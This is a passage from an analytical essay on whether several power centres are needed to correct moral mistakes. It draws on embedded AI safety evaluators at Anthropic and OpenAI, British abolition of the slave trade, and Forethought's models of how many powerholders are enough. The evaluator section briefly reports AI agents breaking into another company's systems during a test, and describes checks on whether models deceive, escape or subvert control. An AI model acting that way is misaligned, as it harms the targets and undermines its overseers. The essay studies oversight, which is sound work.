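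An AI system that argues on request is a devil's advocate, and Nemeth's results suggest that people learn less from a critic who is playing a role. This may not apply to AI, since her participants believed they were dealing with other people. Software is easier to silence than a human adviser, because it argues only as long as the ruler wants it to and can't resign in protest. If all his AI systems had the blind spots that today's models share, asking them for millions of value systems might not turn up the missing one.

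### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun experimenting with letting outsiders criticize them from within. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

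The two companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could say. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that both were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

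On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got offices, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

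METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. However, readers can't fully judge the evidence, because competition between companies limited what METR could tell the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

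OpenAI has offered less. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire:

| Evaluator | What it will do at OpenAI | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Access still subject to agreement |
| Apollo Research | Six people study for four months whether models try to subvert control | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
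| Transluce | Review the company's alignment tests for six weeks | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's access isn't "employee-like". However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

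Evaluators' access to employees matters because employees know where to look for problems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the evaluator groups seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

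Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, but even a mistaken belief that talking is dangerous would keep people quiet. If each of fifty employees has a 10% chance of noticing a problem, at least one will almost certainly notice it. But if only one in ten of those who notice dare to report it, the chance that evaluators hear of it is about 40%.

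The evaluators aren't fully independent of the companies or of each other. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to miss, it would miss at both. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the METR staff and another researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered much worse than people's.

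The evaluators also look for a limited set of mistakes. They ask whether models deceive people or escape control, and whether the company would notice, but nobody has hired them to ask whether the company's aims are right. They have no power to stop a project, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if findings don't affect the companies' decisions.

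Bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank that dislikes their report can't end their access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) now proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which would bring their position closer to that of bank supervisors. This could work for Anthropic and OpenAI because the American government has authority over both. A power that ruled the whole world would have no government above it, so its evaluators would keep their access only as long as its own courts and voters could defend that access.

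## The abolition of the slave trade as a test of one dissenting power

British campaigners persuaded Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807, and British governments then spent sixty years trying to make other countries give it up. Their success suggests the hypothesis that when several powers share a moral mistake, only one of them has to recognize it and act for the mistake to be corrected. This would hold whether the world had two powers or five.

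Denmark, revolutionary France and Haiti all acted against slavery or the slave trade before Britain did, but the trade continued without them, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis.

### From a Quaker dispute to an act of Parliament

The first organized opposition came from Quakers. Brown thinks dissent could spread among them because they had no fixed doctrine and no hierarchy to decide what members could say. Many Quakers had owned slaves, and the early objectors wanted to purify their sect, not to change the law.

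American Quakers also supplied some of the early arguments. In 1767, Anthony Benezet of Philadelphia published a warning to Great Britain about slavery, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from it for his own pamphlet. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) finds that foreigners had almost no influence on the British movement after that.

The American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue. Brown describes an earlier conspiracy of silence in the British Empire, which lasted until the political elite split over America and each side found it useful to accuse the other. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Rivals can therefore expose a fault they share, even though each can accuse the other of it in return. But the accusations changed little at first.

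It isn't clear how many Britons already thought slavery was wrong. Kaufmann and Pape say most did by the middle of the century. The historian Adam Hochschild, whom History Reclaimed cites, thinks nine out of ten Londoners in 1787 would have laughed at anyone who wanted to stop it. Both could be right, since people can disapprove of slavery and still find the idea of ending it absurd.

In 1787 campaigners founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. Supporters sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92. The second set had about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men. Most of the money and organization came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting sects made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807, and the law barred Dissenters from many offices. They let Anglicans such as Thomas Clarkson and the member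 of Parliament William Wilberforce lead in public, because Anglicans seemed less threatening.

In the House of Commons, about thirty "Saints" opposed the trade out of religious conviction, and between twenty and thirty-six members firmly supported the West Indian planters and merchants. Neither group could win alone. Kaufmann and Pape call the solution a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favorite issues. The Saints agreed on nothing except slavery, so they had no votes to trade. Politicians supported them anyway because the cause was popular. Abolition let the ruling Tories seem responsive without giving more people the vote, and it was the easiest reform for the more reform-minded Whigs to obtain.

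War with France delayed the campaign for over a decade. British republicans supported abolition, and France itself abolished slavery in 1794, so conservatives came to see the cause as revolutionary. The government suppressed most reform societies but left alone the religious groups the campaign depended on. After Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, the British could present abolition as proof that they were better than the French. In 1806 a new Whig-dominated government banned the trade to colonies captured from France, and in 1807 it banned the trade entirely.

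### Emancipation

Campaigners had expected planters to treat their slaves better once they couldn't buy new ones. When this didn't happen, the campaigners began in 1823 to demand that Britain free all the slaves in its colonies. By 1831 their national society had links to 1,300 local ones. The next year Parliament extended the vote, and Dissenters became about a fifth of the electorate.

Enslaved people also affected the outcome. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted many people in Britain. Leon-Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. The effect accounts for 37 to 43 votes. Revolts made slaves a riskier investment, which made giving them up for compensation more attractive.

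In 1833 campaigners presented over 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters. Parliament then passed a law to free more than 800,000 enslaved people. It paid their owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output, and paid the enslaved nothing. It also required them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until another campaign ended that system in 1838.

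### Making other countries stop

Britain's withdrawal left a large gap in the trade. According to Kaufmann and Pape, British ships had carried 52% of the people shipped as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil had imported about 771,000 people in the 1790s. If nobody had replaced the British ships, about 370,000 a decade would have remained. Instead, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade from 1811 to 1850. Other traders had therefore taken over roughly two fifths of the business that Britain gave up. (The comparison is rough because the first figure counts people who arrived and the second counts people shipped.)

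Most Atlantic states agreed in principle to ban the slave trade, but few enforced their bans. Brazil outlawed slave imports in 1831, and its traders switched to small, fast ships packed with children and adolescents. The Royal Navy couldn't lawfully stop a foreign ship in peacetime without a treaty allowing it, so slavers sailed under whichever flag still protected them from searches, often the American one.

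British trade policy also undermined Britain's efforts against the slave trade. Until 1846 import duties favored sugar from British colonies, where slavery had ended. Parliament then began to equalize the duties to make sugar cheaper, and planters in Cuba and Brazil bought more slaves to meet the new demand. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025) calls this a tragic consequence for third parties.

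How much the navy achieved is disputed. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan's *The Long Campaign* (2025) found that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly, even though they occupied over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at the peak, around 1850. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them, a number equal to about 7% of the 2.1 million people whom slavers shipped from 1811 to 1850. Many of those taken off the ships then had to work as apprentices or serve in the British forces, and The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* concludes that they rarely experienced true freedom.

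The largest fall came after Brazil passed a new law against the trade in 1850 and enforced it. By then, nearly 80% of Atlantic slave voyages sailed under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag.

Kaufmann and Pape nevertheless credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. The two findings are compatible if Brazil acted because Britain forced it to. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and Brazil passed the new law within three months. On this reading, the patrols achieved much more by threatening the government that let slavers land than by catching slavers at sea, which had little effect.

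### What dissent cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain about 5,000 lives, mostly from disease. They put the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years:

| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading and supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
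| Lost exports to West Africa and the West Indies | 0.71% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |

These figures add up to 1.95%, although Kaufmann and Pape state the total as 1.78%. Either way, most of the cost was income that Britain could have earned by continuing the slave trade. The historian Alan Lester complains that campaigners for a naval memorial have attributed the whole sum to the patrols, when enforcement cost only about a fortieth of it. He adds that Britons had profited from the trade for about two hundred years before they began paying to end it.

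Any power that gives up a profitable wrong loses the income from it, whether or not others follow. Enforcing the ban on others cost Britain much less than the lost income, but only because it already had by far the strongest navy.

### Dissenters who could not make others follow

Denmark acted first, announcing in 1792 that it would end its slave trade from the start of 1803. Officials expected Britain to abolish its trade soon, and they used the decade before the ban to help planters prepare. The state lent planters money to buy more Africans and encouraged them to import women, so that births would replace imports after the ban. Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister who promoted the ban, owned plantations himself. Danish ships carried only about 1% of the people taken across the Atlantic, so the ban made little difference to the total, and Denmark could not impose it on other countries.

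France was a much stronger dissenter. Enslaved people in its richest colony, Saint-Domingue, had been in revolt since 1791. In 1793, French officials there freed the enslaved population, partly to win their help as soldiers against invading British and Spanish forces. Paris extended emancipation to all French colonies the following year. The war thus pushed France toward correcting the mistake, but it made British conservatives more hostile to doing so. British troops captured Martinique in 1794 and kept slavery there.

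Napoleon reversed France's emancipation policy in 1802. His troops crushed resistance in Guadeloupe and restored slavery, but in Saint-Domingue an army of formerly enslaved people defeated the French and founded Haiti in 1804. Emancipation survived where the people it freed had become a power center of their own, which fits Anderson's view that people with power rarely give up self-serving beliefs until those they harm can push back.

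Haiti could do little to end slavery elsewhere. Its most effective intervention came in 1816, when President Alexandre Pétion gave Simón Bolívar arms for his war against Spain in return for a promise to free slaves in the lands he liberated. Other states mostly treated Haiti as a threat, and France recognized it only in 1825, in exchange for a huge payment to former slaveholders.

The United States banned slave imports in 1808, the first year its constitution allowed. No mass movement like Britain's accompanied the ban, and some planters in states such as Virginia stood to gain from it because they had slaves to sell to other states. Slavery continued to grow within the country, and the government did almost nothing to stop slavers from using the American flag until 1862.

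None of these four powers ended the Atlantic trade by breaking with it, so the hypothesis is false if it means that any one dissenting power is enough. It might still be true of a dissenter strong enough to coerce the rest.

### Why Britain acted

Different explanations for Britain's decision imply different numbers of powers needed for error correction. If economic change made slavery unprofitable, every slaveholding power would eventually face the same pressure, and a dissenter would only speed up abolition. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known economic argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), where he held that the West Indian colonies were in decline and that British industry and free trade no longer needed them.

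The evidence doesn't support the claim that the West Indies were in decline. The New York Review of Books describes how Seymour Drescher used trade statistics in 1977 to show that West Indian commerce was growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape report that the colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in 1803–07. The colonies' sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. According to a review quoted on the Victorian Web, the historian David Brion Davis thought that expanding the slave trade would have served British interests best.

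In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy writes that Williams's other claim, about free-market ideas, has held up better. But the sugar duties count against a simple version of that claim, because free trade meant buying more sugar grown by slaves. Historians still disagree. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, writes that the economic explanation has become the general consensus, whereas Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited.

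Kaufmann and Pape themselves attribute abolition to domestic politics. Dissenters feared that God would punish England for its sins, and they saw slavery as part of the same corrupt system as the church and aristocracy that held them down. Fighting it was a way to reform their own country, which is why they would sacrifice so much to help strangers. They succeeded because the main parties needed them. From 1835 to 1857, the gap between the parties' shares of the vote was 4 to 16 percentage points, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. In 1841 the Whig government fell after it proposed to let in more slave-grown sugar.

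On this account, Britain was a single power center containing many partly independent groups. Clarkson pictured them as tributaries of one great river, and the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) adds that the movement divided again after 1833. Quakers, Methodists, local societies and rival politicians could each act without the others' permission, but none of them could change the law alone. The outcome depended on competition among them, so Britain might never have acted against the trade if it had had the same navy but a single unchallenged party.

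Brown gives more weight to chance. He told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, and he knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. In his view the movement depended on the peculiar aftermath of the American Revolution and even on particular individuals, so it would have looked different if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but Wyman-McCarthy notes that he stresses the choices activists made, while Brown stresses the unusual moment in which they made them.

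Many reviewers of MacAskill's book found it hard to believe that slavery could have survived into the present, and some offered economic or cultural reasons why it would have ended anyway. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee existed, and Denmark announced its ban before Britain did, which also counts against Brown. These cases aren't very independent, though, since Quakers were active in Pennsylvania and the Danes were watching the debate in London. But Brown goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, because Haiti did.

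If Brown is right, more powers would help, because each gives a rare combination of circumstances another chance to occur. But a movement in one of fifty small powers would probably leave that power in Denmark's position.

### If Britain had faced an equal

Britain's treatment of other countries suggests what would have happened without naval dominance, because some of them were much harder to bully than others:

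| Country | What Britain did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Searched its ships without consent from 1839 | Signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | Searched its ships from 1845 and attacked slavers in its harbors in 1850 | Enforced a ban from 1850 |
| France | Obtained an agreement on mutual searches in 1831 | Made Britain suspend it in 1845, then freed its slaves after a revolution in 1848 |
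| United States | Claimed a right to check ships flying its flag in 1841 | Made Britain back down, then agreed to searches in 1862 |

Coercion worked only on weak countries. France freed its slaves because of a revolution at home. The United States accepted searches of its ships during its civil war, when most of the slave states had left Congress. A strong power could also shield a weak one. In 1858 Britain began stopping suspected slavers in Cuban waters but withdrew when American anger raised fears that the United States might seize the island. Cuba went on importing slaves until 1867.

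Two equal powers would therefore have had to correct themselves separately. The nearest historical example is the period from 1794 to 1802. France abolished slavery in 1794, Britain didn't follow, and France restored it in 1802. In 1805 Admiral Nelson wrote to a Jamaican planter, cursing the doctrine of "Wilberforce and his hypocritical allies" (quoted in Petley, 2015). A few months later he died winning the battle of Trafalgar, after which the French and Spanish fleets were no longer serious rivals to Britain's. Without that victory, Britain would have found it much harder to give up a slave trade that its enemy could take over, let alone to police it.

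The more powers there are, the less a dissenter who can't coerce the others is likely to reduce a harmful trade by giving it up. If a power with a share s of the trade withdraws and others take over a fraction r of that share, the trade shrinks by s × (1 − r). With Britain's share of 52% and the replacement rate of about 39% implied by the figures above, the trade shrinks by about 32%. At the same replacement rate, the withdrawal of one of two equal powers would reduce it by 31%, one of five by 12%, and one of fifty by about 1%. The true reduction with many powers would probably be even smaller, because more competitors would be filling a smaller gap.

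Rivalry did help Britain in one respect. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that foreign resistance made some Britons more determined, because continuing the campaign had become a matter of national prestige. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the African patrols, and Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main influence on members' votes. Resistance from an equal rival might have had the same effect on public opinion, but it would also have made the policy far more dangerous.

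### How much one case can prove

Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. Such an extreme case can help suggest a theory, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often dissenters succeed. Suppose we have no idea how often a dominant dissenting power ends a shared wrong, and treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one success, a reasonable estimate of the rate is two thirds, but there is still a 90% chance that the true rate is between 22% and 97%. Even this gives the case too much weight, because researchers picked it after they knew how it ended.

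The other dissenters add less evidence than their number suggests, because they influenced one another. Denmark acted partly because it expected Britain to, and Britain delayed partly because France had acted. The five cases are therefore closer to two or three independent observations.

A dominant power can also impose its mistakes. Victorian Britain forced other countries to give up the slave trade, and in the same decades it fought wars that helped open China to opium. In 1840 the navy sent fewer ships against slavers because it needed ships for the first of these wars. Britain's naval strength did not ensure that it would be on the right side, so the hypothesis needs a dissenter that is correct as well as strong.

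Kaufmann and Pape propose testing their explanation on other costly moral actions, such as Norway's unusually generous foreign aid, and on cases where states considered acting but did not, such as the Allies' failure to bomb Auschwitz. The second kind is probably more informative about how many powers are enough, because it includes unsuccessful dissenters.

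## Estimates of how many powerholders are enough

Britain could turn against the slave trade because some of its people already thought it was wrong. If very few people held power, perhaps none of them would start with the right view. Forethought's essay on moral diversity estimates that it would take between 10,000 and a million powerholders to make it likely that at least one did, provided they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. Forethought published the essay on April 14, 2026, without naming an individual author.

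The essay sets a higher standard than correcting errors. It is about how many powerholders would give the best chance, once AI has made enormous resources available, including distant galaxies, of a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could. Powerholders here are people rather than states or companies, so one country whose citizens really shared power could contain millions of them.

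### Rare people with the right values

The essay's first model, which it credits to MacAskill, has three types of people:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, have the correct values and want to use as many resources as possible to promote them.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
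- Easygoers, by far the most common type, want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about the rest.

Suppose these people bid for space at an auction. Easygoers spend their money nearby, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. The value of the future is then the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies, or zero if there are no bodhisattvas.

If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, N randomly chosen powerholders include at least one of the two with probability 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. When they do, the bodhisattvas' share is p/(p + q) on average. The expected value, as a fraction of the maximum, is therefore

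p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

| Powerholders | p and q both 1 in 100 | Both 1 in 10,000 | Both 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| 50 | 32% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 43% | 1% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | 43% |

The right number depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows. Forethought estimates it by multiplying three guesses: that 0.1% to 50% of people would be committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four. If one in four people were bodhisattvas and another one in four were rivals, two powerholders would achieve 37.5% of the maximum and five would achieve 48%.

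Because even the order of magnitude is uncertain, each tenfold increase in powerholders should, by the essay's estimate, add about as much value as the last, up to roughly 100,000 or a million. Averaged across the table's three columns, the expected value is about 2% with five powerholders, 11% with fifty, 20% with 1,000 and 31% with 10,000. But if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, adding powerholders soon stops helping. With one rival in ten people and one bodhisattva in 10,000, the expected value cannot exceed 0.1%.

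Nearly all of the gain from having more powerholders comes from trade. If powerholders simply kept equal shares of everything, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be p, or 1 in 10,000 in the middle column, however many powerholders there were. The commenter OscarD made this point in reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* Choosing fewer people at random makes it more likely that none of them has the right values, but also that an unusually large share of them do, so the variance grows while the average stays the same. Concentrating power is still bad if the first few percent of power in good hands achieve more than later ones, as they do when bodhisattvas can get distant galaxies by giving up little in trade. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he had intended.

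The model is less informative about stopping a wrong than about adding something good. Its bodhisattvas buy things that hardly anyone else wants, whereas slaveholders wanted to keep their slaves. Parliament bought out Britain's slaveholders in 1833, but only after campaigners had won over a majority, and at a price that a lone dissenter could not have paid.

### Goods that many people value a little

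Trade can also help when nobody is selfless. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may care about it too little to pay for it alone, yet everyone may be better off if they all pay.

Suppose each of N people has one unit to spend. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1 to the person who spends it, and a unit spent on the public good is worth m to everyone. If they all agree to fund the public good, each person gets m × N, so the agreement is worth making when N is at least 1/m. If m is 0.1, five people would get only 0.5 each and would rather fund their private projects, while twenty people would get 2 each.

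Forethought guesses that m is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and 1. On that assumption, two powerholders could fund 5% of such goods, five could fund 12%, fifty 28%, and 10,000 67%. Everyone would prefer to let the others pay, so these figures hold only if there are either unbreakable contracts or a government that can tax people.

A larger group can also split into smaller deals. In the essay's example, people value copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and pure pleasure, wherever it occurs, at 0.11. Ten people from ten nations would agree to fund pleasure, which gives each of them 1.1. According to the essay, twenty people, two from each nation, would fund national glory instead. This is a mistake, because by the essay's own figures glory would give each of them 1.6 and pleasure 2.2. But a split is still possible. Ten people from five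 nations, two from each, would choose glory, because it would give each of them 1.6 and pleasure would give 1.1. The grouping of people can therefore matter as much as their number.

### Argument among equals, and superreflectors

Forethought estimates that ten to a hundred powerholders are enough to get most of the benefit of arguing with equals. Even a joint coup by an AI company and a government might be less bad in this respect than a coup by either alone, because the two groups would probably have different outlooks.

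It may take more powerholders for at least one to hold a rare moral view. That powerholder could have AI develop the best version of the view and then try to persuade the others. People without power could try too, but they might lack the computing resources or be afraid to push too hard.

A single superreflector, who has AI argue for every value system it can find or invent, could do the work of all these champions. Forethought therefore thinks that extra champions add little once there is likely to be one superreflector, and estimates that they stop helping at about 10,000 powerholders. A 95% chance of having at least one superreflector would take 29 powerholders if one person in ten would be one, and about 30,000 if only one in 10,000 would be.

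One powerholder might be enough if every ruler were sure to become a superreflector and act on the results. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reports that a surprising number of early readers expected even a world dictator to have a good chance of reaching a near-best future. They thought that, with enough help from AI, the dictator would find out what is good and want to bring it about.

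Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt both parts of this. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler could tell AI to reason only from premises he already accepts. He might also reject a conclusion that took the AI the equivalent of a million years to reach, because he couldn't follow the reasoning or disliked the person he would have to become to accept it. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

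Long reflection might even make people's values diverge further. Today, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what they want can both support better health care, because health serves both aims. With far more power over their own minds, the first might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, and the second might see little value in such a life. A superreflector would have heard the case for both lives but would still have to choose what to do with their share of the world.

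### Destroyers and well-meaning mistakes

More powerholders also means more chances of getting a terrible one. The essay's last model adds destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If even one is present, the value of the future is zero. Forethought offers, as a "wild guess", a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Keeping bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each gives these results:

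| Rate of destroyers | Value with 10,000 powerholders | Value with 1 million | Best number of powerholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | nearly 0% | about 5,500 |
| 1 in a million | 43% | 18% | about 27,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 43% | 50% | about 50,000 |

The essay gives this model less weight than the others, on the grounds that one person probably couldn't do so much damage. The other powerholders might, for instance, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. In any case, destroyers are no reason to prefer two powerholders to five, because even at the highest rate in the table, the chance that one of the five is a destroyer is only 0.05%.

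Mistakes by people who mean well become a problem with far fewer powerholders. In "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the group, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

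Suppose five AI developers must each decide whether to release a new kind of system. Its true value to the world is −1, and each developer's estimate varies around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that the release would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. With two developers it is 29%, and with fifty it is almost 100%. The same formula gives the chance that at least one center notices a mistake, but here one center's error is enough to cause harm. If release required a majority of the five, the chance would fall to about 3%.

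Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position talk to one another first, allow for the most optimistic person deciding, or defer to what the group as a whole would choose. Allowing for optimism can work very well. If each of the five developers releases a system only when its own estimate is above +1, a system worth −1 gets released 11% of the time and one worth +1 gets released 97% of the time. A lone developer who releases anything with a positive estimate would release them 16% and 84% of the time. Five cautious developers are therefore better than one at both blocking the harmful system and releasing the beneficial one, though competition may make them less cautious.

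A rule against acting alone would also restrain a dissenter who was right. Whether the rule makes sense depends largely on whether others could undo the action. The Danish government could have reopened its slave trade if ending it had been a mistake, but nobody can take back an AI model once people all over the world have downloaded it.

### Whether powerholders would trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade between people with different values is the most likely way to reach a near-best future. AI could make contracts impossible to break and bargaining very easy. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth while people who want to create as much happiness as possible settle distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that at least about one person in a million would come to hold the right values and act on them. That is at least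 about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, but a group of two or five powerholders would almost certainly include none of them.

*Convergence and Compromise* also describes several ways trade could fail. People whose ordinary wants AI has satisfied may start to want galaxies for their own sake, as collectors want stamps, and then there would be no resources they would give up for little in return. Vast wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous. The paper estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Powerholders could also threaten to create things that others find horrible unless they get what they want, and a majority could ban whatever a minority values most.

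MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will have 5% to 10% of the value it could have, leaving aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. His earlier estimate was below 1%. Replying to OscarD, Moorhouse added that both harm and good may grow with the number of powerholders. He also tentatively suggested that a powerholder with few others to trade with would gain less from trading.

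### Several powers with slightly wrong values

Writers on AI risk often worry that values are fragile, meaning that slightly different values, pursued with enough power, lead to a very different world. If so, several powers may be little better than one. Suppose five powers divide the universe, and each fills its part with whatever it values most. Someone whose values differ slightly from all five might find almost nothing worthwhile in any of the parts. A sixth power would help only if it happened to have exactly the right values.

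People often feel that a balance of power must help, and there are two plausible ways it could. Rivals might keep one another from pushing any single value to extremes, or their conflicts and bargains might produce something better than any of them had planned. But nobody seems to have shown how either would make the result better for someone whose values none of the powers shares.

The fragility of values is a much stronger reason to doubt that five powers would reach a near-best future than to doubt that they could stop an atrocity. People who disagree about the best possible life can still agree that slavery is wrong, so a power with slightly wrong values could recognize and help end most of the mistakes in this history.

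### Powerholders who resemble one another

Forethought's figures assume that powerholders are as varied as people chosen at random. It calls this a major limitation, because people who seized power together would be much more alike. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to fifty groups and everyone in a group had the same values, they would count as only fifty random draws. With bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each, the expected value would fall from 43% to 0.5%. Five AI developers whose leaders and models already share many assumptions may count as fewer than five draws.

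The process that gives people power selects for certain traits. Coups favor people willing to carry them out, and such people may be less likely than others to have good values or listen to criticism. Forethought leaves this out of its models, along with the unfairness of excluding almost everyone from power. It suspects that including such considerations would raise the best number of powerholders above its range.

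A large electorate doesn't meet the requirement just by being large, because voters lack the kind of power that powerholders have in the models. Each powerholder in the auction can spend a share of the world's resources without anyone's permission. A voter in a country of a hundred million can't withdraw a hundred-millionth of the national budget and spend it on a cause the majority rejects. To get the benefits of the first model, a democracy would have to leave its minorities some resources and the freedom to use them.
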